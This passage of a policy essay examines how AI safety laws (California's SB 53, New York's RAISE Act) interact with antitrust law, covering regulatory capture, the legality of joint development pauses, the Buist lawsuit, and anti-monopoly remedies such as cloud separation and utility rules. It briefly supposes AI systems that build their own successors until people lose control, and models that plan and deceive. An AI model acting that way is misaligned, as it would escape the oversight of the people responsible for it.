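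Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would harm innovation across the country. The group advised against thresholds based on a company's properties, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built an influential model despite its small size. Wiener still used a revenue threshold in the replacement.

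Business groups used this advice to argue against SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They complained that it ignored small developers of dangerous models. This is nearly the reverse of the charge that safety laws favour large companies, since the groups wanted the law to cover more small ones. The objection may also have been convenient, because a law that covered small developers would have had more opponents.

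The threshold is a concession for AI safety groups. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws may then be necessary. The computing threshold may also go out of date, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

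### The joint sponsorship

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or lead the campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Two were AI safety groups, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. The third was Economic Security California Action, part of a national network that campaigns to give ordinary Americans more economic power. It also sponsored SB 53, alongside Encode and another AI safety group, the Secure AI Project.

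Economic Security California Action also works on antitrust law. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, covers agreements between companies but not a dominant company acting alone. In a letter in December 2024, less than three months after the veto, the organisation urged the California Law Revision Commission to recommend closing this gap. It also asked for the law to state clearly that workers can suffer antitrust injuries. The American Economic Liberties Project and seven other groups endorsed the letter, which appears in the Commission's *First Supplement to Memorandum 2025-11* (2025).

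In a press release from the California State Senate, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, presented SB 1047 as a way to "hold Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". As introduced, the bill included two measures the organisation wanted, a plan for publicly owned computing power called CalCompute and a rule on "fair and transparent pricing", in the words of its *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024).

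The bill's pricing rule was a traditional anti-monopoly measure. It would have required companies that sold access to large models or computing clusters to publish a uniform price list, and forbidden them to discriminate unlawfully between customers. A public price list would have made it harder for a cloud company that sold its own model to quietly overcharge a rival developer that rented its computing power. Universities and public bodies could still have received discounts.

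Wiener dropped the uniform-pricing rule in August 2024. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, start-ups and larger companies had both warned of unintended consequences. Start-ups could lose from uniform prices, because a cloud company may offer a promising new customer a private discount. The same amendments abolished a proposed state division for frontier models and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The safety side of the partnership therefore lost provisions too, but the anti-monopoly side lost its only direct rule on how large companies treat their customers and rivals.

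SB 53 did not restore the pricing rule. Economic Security California Action kept the CalCompute plan, which depends on funding from the legislature, and gained public reports from the largest developers. The AI safety groups gained a law on catastrophic risk and a partner who could defend it for other reasons. They gave up a lot, including independent audits and protection for contractors who report dangers. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

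The partners borrowed each other's arguments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told legislators that SB 1047 would help in "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". After the Assembly passed SB 53, Olle warned that control of the market by "a handful of giants" put public safety at risk, according to Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). The groups' joint work is better evidence of an alliance than a shared signature, because they wrote and defended two bills together over two years and stayed partners after a veto and the loss of the pricing rule.

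The evidence about the wider anti-monopoly movement is weaker. The committee's June 2024 and September 2025 analyses list neither the American Economic Liberties Project nor the Open Markets Institute as a registered supporter. SB 53 did attract support from unions, children's groups and the campaigning arm of TechEquity, which had endorsed the antitrust letter. One organisation with both anti-monopoly and AI safety goals did much to connect the two movements.

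### Why SB 1047 failed

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and both houses approved the final version. But Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after prominent Democrats and much of the technology industry had opposed it.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, used a version of the capture argument when she said, in a statement reproduced by Publicnow, that California should enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". The trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill favoured large companies by placing heavier duties on newly trained models than on models adapted from existing ones. It had a point about new developers who spend more than $100 million on a model, but not about the many start-ups that would never come near that amount.

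Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. He also objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so does SB 53. The more important difference is probably in the duties the bills impose. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no audits, and no ban on releasing a dangerous model, so a governor worried about driving AI companies out of California could accept it more easily.

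New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

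### Approval before release

A law that makes companies wait for permission is much more likely to reduce competition than one that makes them publish a report. Suppose a regulator takes three months to approve each new model. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A challenger that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need $150 million to survive the wait. If its investors cannot predict whether the regulator will approve the model, they may not provide the money.

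The revenue threshold that makes SB 53 easy on challengers would leave a serious gap in an approval system. A model that could help someone start an epidemic is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue, so a regulator that can block dangerous models needs to be able to block them from small companies too.

Neither California bill created a licence, though SB 1047 came closer. Its June 2024 version would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release from 2028. The RAISE Act has a requirement that resembles a licence, since large frontier developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a required share, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). But filing a statement is much easier than proving a model safe. The penalty for failing to file is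 $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). That comes to $365,000 a year for companies that each earn more than $500 million.

The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against newer proposals, such as Amodei's plan to let the government block releases, which he models on aviation safety. Aviation is an awkward comparison for anyone worried about monopoly, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The cost of designing an aircraft explains much of this concentration, but certification also contributes.

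Some of the harm to competition is avoidable. The government could pay for testing or charge fees in proportion to revenue, and it could set deadlines for its own decisions. It could also publish its tests in advance so that a challenger could run them during training. An anti-monopoly group could reasonably ask for these measures before it agrees to an approval requirement. Companies would still lose time waiting for approval, and a regulator may need more time for an unusual model than for the next version of a familiar one. That delay may well be justified if approval prevents a catastrophe.

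### Evidence from European privacy law

The best-known study of a technology law's effect on market concentration examines the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compares the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. These suppliers handled jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic.

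Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

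This is good evidence that a law aimed partly at powerful companies can help them, at least for a while, but it is weaker evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The privacy law applied to small suppliers as well as large ones, whereas the state AI laws exempt small developers from most duties. Many suppliers also lost business because customers dropped them, which is different from being unable to afford compliance. A website that shared visitors' data with a careless supplier could get into legal trouble itself, so it had a reason to keep only the suppliers it trusted most.

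A hospital that buys an AI model has no such duty under SB 53. If a future law made customers responsible for choosing a safe model, the comparison would be much closer. A cautious hospital might then choose Google or OpenAI because that choice would be easier to defend in court, even if a smaller company's model was just as safe.

### What lobbying can and cannot show

The largest companies mostly lobbied against strict safety laws, which suggests they didn't expect those laws to protect them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047 and would not support SB 53 without changes. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, in an August 2024 letter to Wiener.

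By contrast, Anthropic's Amodei wrote to Newsom after the August amendments that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. The company fully supported the weaker SB 53. It told legislators in a letter that the bill would make existing practices compulsory, and that without it developers could face growing pressure to cut safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

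Anthropic would gain commercially from a law that makes rivals publish what it already publishes, because complying would cost them more. But that cost would fall mainly on other large developers, since SB 53 exempts small ones. Anthropic's gain is a reason to be suspicious of its motives, but it isn't the kind of capture that Sacks described.

Lobbying records have limits as evidence. A company can oppose a law that would hurt it and still benefit if the law hurts its rivals more. It may also support a weak bill to avoid a strict one, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't prove that the bill was good for safety. Trade associations speak for many members at once, and a lobbyist for start-up investors has reasons to exaggerate the cost to start-ups. The investment firm a16z opposed SB 1047, as the capture theory would predict of a firm that invests in challengers. Still, the record counts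 against the claim that the leading companies wrote these laws to protect themselves. It is more consistent with most of them wanting fewer rules and one wanting modest rules.

### What data would settle the matter

Figures on compliance costs would be more useful than either side's letters. Each frontier developer would need to report how much a law adds to its spending on legal work, testing, audits and safety staff. Total spending would overstate the law's cost, because the leading developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53. If the law raises a developer's safety budget from $100 million to $101 million, the law costs that developer $1 million.

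Researchers would then need to compare those costs with revenue and with the cost of training a model, especially for companies just above and below $500 million in revenue. A statistical comparison would be weak because there are so few frontier developers, so researchers would also need interviews and internal records. These could show how many days the law delayed each release, whether investors backed out because of it, and whether customers switched to a larger supplier for legal reasons.

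Some evidence should begin to arrive in 2027. New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements, which will show whether new companies keep growing past the threshold. If challengers near the threshold spend a far larger share of their revenue on compliance than the leaders do, and some sell themselves to larger rivals as a result, then Sacks has a good case even against disclosure laws. If their compliance costs are small and new companies keep joining the list, the debate should shift to laws that require approval before release, which pose a greater risk to competition.

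## May AI companies agree to slow down?

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a regulator if they all agreed to. The heads of several frontier developers publicly backed the idea in September 2026, and within a week some of their customers had sued them. Agreements between competitors are suspect under American antitrust law, even when they are well meant. Anyone who wants a joint slowdown therefore has to find a lawful way to arrange it or persuade the government to change the rules.

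### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little. For example, a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill can't buy from another. Courts therefore apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

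A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning they break the law whatever their purpose. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group, because they almost always hurt customers. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. Defendants have a much better chance under this test, but the cases are slow and expensive.

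A joint pause looks much like a limit on output. Suppose three companies each release a better model every four months and agree to do so every eight months instead. Customers get half as many improvements, while each company sells its old model for longer and delays the cost of training the next one. If three steelmakers agreed to halve production, they would probably be breaking the law, even if their aim was to reduce pollution.

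Courts sometimes make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some things to have a league at all. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so this reasoning doesn't help them much. They might do better with another exception that Felstead mentions, for arrangements that judges have little experience with.

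The Department of Justice and the FTC, which share federal antitrust enforcement, can't protect the companies just by deciding not to sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead thinks companies could probably test each other's models and report accidents to each other without breaking the law. But they would have to be careful about what else they revealed. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model might learn its release date, and could then delay its own model. Companies also couldn't agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they spent the extra money on safety research.

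### Three ways to pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for pausing AI development when tests reveal a danger. Evaluators check frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated and met agreed safety thresholds. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) finds that the legal risk depends heavily on what the companies promise.

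A voluntary pause, in which each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, carries little antitrust risk because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch their rivals and act alike. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 therefore look legally safe if each company decided alone. But a company that pauses alone may lose its lead.

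A binding agreement would solve that problem but create the greatest legal risk. Each company would promise the others that it would have its models tested, report any failures, and pause when a rival's model failed. A court could treat this as a plain agreement to restrict output and hold it illegal per se.

AI companies could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell every company to pause if one model failed. The companies would make no direct promises to each other. If the auditor was independent and used fixed tests, the companies' lawyers could plausibly ask courts to apply the rule of reason. However, one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work, and courts have punished rivals for coordinating through a middleman, so separate contracts might not protect the companies.

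Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help prove that an agreement exists. A company that doesn't trust its rivals will want a firm commitment, a way to check that they have stopped, and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could show a jury each of these terms. Leaving them out would reduce the legal risk but give companies less reason to trust that their rivals will pause.

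OpenAI's charter raises the same difficulty because it commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without some agreement. Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate section 1, though the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that this may never matter.

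### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it saves lives. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

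The court objected to the kind of argument the engineers made. Under the rule of reason, judges consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition. Congress has already decided that competition is good, so defendants can't argue to a judge that their industry would be better off with less of it. An AI company that defends a pause on the grounds that racing is dangerous makes almost the same argument as the engineers. It can take that argument to Congress, just as engineers can ask legislators for stricter building codes.

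Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. A pause that followed a failed test and had independent monitoring would be easier to defend than an open-ended one. The companies could also argue that reliable safety tests help customers choose between products. That is a good argument for sharing tests but a weak one for a pause, because a pause leaves customers with fewer products.

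Even a company that expects to win an antitrust suit might decide that a pause isn't worth years in court and the risk of triple damages.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

By late June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The institute warned that small flaws in today's models could grow as models built new ones, until people lost control. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The institute called for developers in several countries to agree on the same conditions for a pause, including what would start and end it and who would decide.

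In an open letter at the end of July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that the industry improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. He was not calling for a halt, since he expected progress to "still seem fast".

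Amodei anticipated the legal problem. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and thought it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Meta refused to join. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

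Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages and want the court to stop the alleged agreement.

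The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. This made subscriptions less valuable, they argue, because subscribers pay partly for the better models that competition should bring. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

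The complaint also argues that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. A company that first asks whether a safety plan is legal may therefore be creating evidence for a later lawsuit. That risk could discourage companies from asking, which seems a good reason for the government to offer a clear way to do so.

The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. A company can praise a rival's proposal without promising to follow it, and the public exchange didn't settle how much each company would slow down or for how long. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it confirms private contact, but the companies could have spent those weeks on lawful safety testing. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how much better each chatbot would have become without the alleged agreement.

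No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Until a court rules, the suit is weak evidence that joint slowdowns are illegal, but good evidence that companies can expect to be sued as soon as they discuss one.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". Rowley's antitrust argument is unusual because it rests on a fear of catastrophe, but it also suits his interests as a lawyer seeking damages.

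The companies now face lawsuits from both directions, because Public Citizen's November suit seeks to halt their new models. A court order to halt them would largely avoid the section 1 problem, since a company that obeys it isn't conspiring with its rivals.

### Objections in Washington

Some senators had tried to help the companies before Amodei's essay made the subject controversial. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence policy bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so senators can use it to pass measures that might fail alone. But attaching an exemption to a long bill on another subject also lets it pass with little public debate, which anti-monopoly campaigners would fear.

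By mid-September an antitrust exemption had prominent opponents. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the FTC, questioned whether companies that wanted permission to limit development together were sincere in asking for more regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely want both a law that binds everyone and permission to cooperate until it passes. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because companies might lose interest in the law once they had permission to cooperate.

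Two Republican senators also objected that day, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, from Law360, reports that the Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

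Law360 describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver covering conversations. That waiver would let engineers compare test results, but it would not make it legal for their employers to delay products together.

The terms of a slowdown would determine whether it shielded the participating companies from competition. If only the four companies in the lawsuit slowed down, Meta and smaller developers would have a chance to catch up. If the agreement also limited who could rent computing power, Google could use its cloud business to hold back companies that had never joined. An antitrust exemption would need to rule that out explicitly.

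### The anti-monopoly answer

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) gives the clearest answer from the anti-monopoly side. Daniel Hanley, who has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, and Arnav Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also tried to show how to structure AI safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They accept that the companies may need to talk, and treat those talks as a temporary substitute for government. An AI safety group could work with that position much more easily than with a demand that rivals never meet.

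Existing law suggests that, without an antitrust exemption, AI companies could hold safety talks about failed tests, accidents and safeguards, but not about prices, customers or release dates. Independent lawyers or government officials could attend and stop any discussion that strayed into the excluded subjects. Each company would then decide alone whether to delay a model, and the participants could publish a record of the talks. The talks could give each company better reasons to pause on its own, though they would not produce a binding pause.

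Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. If Miller is right, companies that refuse to cooperate on testing until Congress grants an exemption have a weak excuse.

Critics of the technology industry also object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and calls an unrestrained race a recipe for the worst outcomes. He trusts Amodei's solution much less, because Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A critic can therefore accept the AI safety movement's account of the danger and still oppose letting the companies manage it.

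### An exemption, guidance or a law

The government could respond with an antitrust exemption, guidance from the agencies, or a law that makes companies slow down:

| | Antitrust exemption | Agency guidance | Binding law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could it allow a joint pause? | Yes, if broad enough | It could only make a legal challenge less likely | Yes, by requiring one |
| Would it block private lawsuits like *Buist*? | Yes, for the conduct it covers | No | Largely, for conduct it requires |
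| Would every frontier developer have to take part? | No | No | Yes, if the law covers them all |
| Who would decide when to slow down? | The companies | The companies | Legislators or a regulator |
| Does Congress have to act? | Usually | No | Yes |

Congress has relaxed antitrust rules for cooperation before. Felstead (2026) discusses two precedents in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to actual losses. Joint testing of AI models would probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that address a specific danger, last for a limited time, and go through an open process that outsiders can review.

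The second precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The Department of Justice and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The May 2025 draft would clearly cover sharing a failed test result, but it would be much harder to argue that agreeing to delay a product is an exchange of information. The bill is therefore a reasonable model for Amodei's narrow waiver but a poor one for a joint slowdown.

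An antitrust exemption would not require any company to take part. Meta could refuse to join, and any participant could leave when its rivals began to catch up. An American exemption would also not protect the companies from European or British competition law, which can apply to agreements made abroad that affect customers in Europe or Britain.

Guidance would be quicker. The Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may not oppose new guidelines even though he distrusts an exemption. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

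The old guidelines would not have helped frontier developers much. They created safety zones for cooperation very unlikely to harm competition, for example when the companies had a combined market share of no more than 20%. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent projects could serve as close substitutes. A pause that included most of the leading developers would fail both tests. New guidelines would therefore have to protect safety work based on what it involves, however large the companies are.

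It is harder to decide how broadly to write rules that let AI companies cooperate. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants the agencies to give companies more certainty about both joint safety testing and working together to build data centres. An anti-monopoly group that supported the first could easily oppose the second. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors in November whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance. Business groups have an interest in looser rules on cooperation generally, so AI safety groups should check that their own arguments aren't helping to win unrelated concessions.

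The companies could also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before they carry it out. Regulators would then see the plan's details while the details could still be changed, rather than learning of them through a lawsuit. But neither a favourable review nor new guidelines would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the customers who filed *Buist*, and a later administration could change its mind.

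A binding law would deal with most of these problems. Companies that stop development because the law requires it are not conspiring, and a company like Meta could not refuse. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would limit capability growth, is one example. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

Both movements could accept this kind of law more easily than an exemption. Lifland and colleagues, whose main aim is to reduce existential risk, propose starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into international coordination. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Public Citizen and Encode both signed September's joint letter for mandatory federal standards. Anti-monopoly campaigners would have their own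 reason to agree, because elected officials would set the limits. Even Amodei proposed principles for legislation in the November follow-up to his essay.

The harder disagreement is about what to do until such a law passes. An AI safety group that expects dangerous self-improving systems within months may prefer a flawed agreement between companies to no slowdown. An anti-monopoly group could reply that companies allowed to police themselves would have less reason to support the law.

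Guidance for joint testing and accident reports is the easiest temporary measure for both sides to accept, because each company would still decide independently whether to release a model. If the AI safety side still wanted permission for a joint pause, it could offer strict conditions: the pause would begin only after a failed test, the government would supervise it, the records would be public, and only Congress could extend it past its expiry date. Anti-monopoly groups might still refuse, though this permission would be much narrower than what the companies have requested.

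## Separation, utility rules and public AI as safety measures

Anti-monopoly campaigners have their own remedies for AI, which would work without an agreement between rival companies. Narechania and Sitaraman describe three main ones. Structural separation would bar a company from owning two layers of the AI supply chain. Public-utility rules would make essential suppliers serve all customers on equal terms. Under a public AI option, government would provide computing power or models alongside private ones. In December 2023, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project and the Open Markets Institute, asked the White House to explore all three.

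Each remedy would change the chance of a catastrophe, and not always for the better.

### Separating cloud companies from AI models

Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a company that rented out computing power could not also sell AI models or the applications built on them. Google would have to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to choose between their cloud businesses and the models they build themselves. Cloud companies might still be able to design chips if regulators decided that this improved the service.

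The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake, with an exception for timber. Some American railroads owned coal mines and also carried coal for rival mines, so they had a reason to give their rivals worse service. But in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not count as a stake in its coal. A modern law would need to specify whether it covers minority investments, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Existing antitrust law may already apply to some of those investments.

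Narechania and Sitaraman favor separation partly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. An equal-service rule is harder to enforce because the regulator has to compare prices and treatment across many customers, and a customer that depends on a cloud company may be afraid to complain.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* has a longer list of possible separations, some of which would affect safety in quite different ways:

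| Possible separation | A company it could affect | Possible effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies may not sell foundation models | Google | Its cloud business would no longer gain from Gemini's success |
| Big Tech companies must sell their cloud businesses | Amazon | The new cloud company would still want customers to train large models |
| Model developers may not enter other AI markets | OpenAI | It might have to give up ChatGPT, and with it direct knowledge of how people misuse its models |
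| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia | Developers would lose a source of money for training |
| Big Tech companies may not own data centres | Meta | An outside supplier could see, and perhaps stop, its largest training runs |

The institute also suggests keeping private-equity firms out of energy utilities, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Separation would improve safety mainly by making cloud companies better gatekeepers. Suppose the government asks them to report any customer that trains a very large model without permission. A cloud company with its own model has a reason to report its rivals promptly and overlook its own violations. Separation would remove that conflict of interest, so regulators could trust the reports more. Cloud companies would also have less reason to spend their profits on winning the AI race.

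Separation would end the company's interest in which developer wins, but it would still earn more when its customers trained bigger models.

The split itself would not add a developer, since Google's Gemini team would be one developer before and after. New developers might appear later, because challengers could rent computing power without paying a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman count this as a benefit. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra developers usually make a disaster more likely, although fair access to computing power might also make losing the race less bad for the loser. A separate Gemini company would also lose the support of Google's advertising profits, so it might have to release models sooner to bring in revenue. Overall, separation looks useful for limiting concentrated power but fairly unreliable as a way to reduce racing.

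### Treating AI as a public utility

Sitaraman told a Senate forum that cloud computing and AI models are like electricity because many other activities depend on them (*Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, 2023). He and Narechania would therefore require cloud companies to accept all customers and publish uniform prices, which regulators could set if necessary. The same duties might apply to model developers when they deal with companies that build applications, and to chipmakers while chips are scarce.

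Related rules would make it easier to switch AI suppliers. American telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers when they change provider. Similarly, a common programming interface would let a company replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting its software. This would reduce dependence on any one developer and let a hospital, for example, quickly leave a developer whose model turned out to be unsafe.

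Another proposal could spread dangerous abilities. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that competitors might have to train a shared model while each keeps its own data private, a method called federated learning. No company could then keep the improvements to itself, which would stop a leader from getting further ahead. But if the shared model learned to write better cyberattacks, every participant would have that ability at once.

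Utility regulators can also control who enters a market. In October 2023, the anti-monopoly scholars Sitaraman and Narechania pointed out in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that governments license pilots and nuclear power plants for safety reasons, and suggested that some AI models might need licences too. They also suggested that regulators could require cloud companies to "know their customers", as banks do, and applications to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace a dangerous one. These proposals include much of what AI safety groups want from a licensing law.

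A regulator with these powers could influence the pace of development. American electricity companies often need state permission to build a power station, and the regulator could require AI developers to get similar permission before a very large training run. It would see the plan before the model existed, much earlier than under a law that requires tests of finished models.

The way utilities earn their profits could, however, encourage faster AI development. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if regulators let a company earn a set percentage on its capital, the company may have a reason to buy more capital than it needs. For an AI developer, the extra capital would be chips and data centres. A regulator that wanted slower development should therefore avoid this method of setting prices, or at least exclude computing power it had not approved from the capital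 on which the developer earns a return.

Utility status may also protect a monopoly. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly for much of the twentieth century. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission backed AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep conversations private, saying the device harmed the telephone service. A court overturned the decision the next year. An AI regulator could similarly protect one developer if it came to rely on that developer's advice about which rival products were safe.

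In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object to comparing AI with utilities at all. They call the comparison part of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers fit AI into familiar categories and miss that some systems now exercise power of their own. Regulators who treat AI like electricity tend to look at how people use it, after developers have already decided what it can do. This is a good objection to treating models as utilities but a weaker one for cloud computing, because rented chips do what the customer programs them to do, much as electricity runs whatever the customer plugs in. A model that can plan and deceive also needs rules about its own behaviour.

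### Equal service and Claude Mythos 5.2

Equal-service rules conflict most directly with safety when a developer has good reason to turn customers away. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic limits Mythos to approved organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

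If a law required Anthropic to offer every model to everyone on the same terms, the company would have to accept requests for Mythos from a vaccine laboratory, a security start-up that competes with Anthropic's own products, and someone who refuses to give a name. That would defeat the purpose of limiting access to the model.

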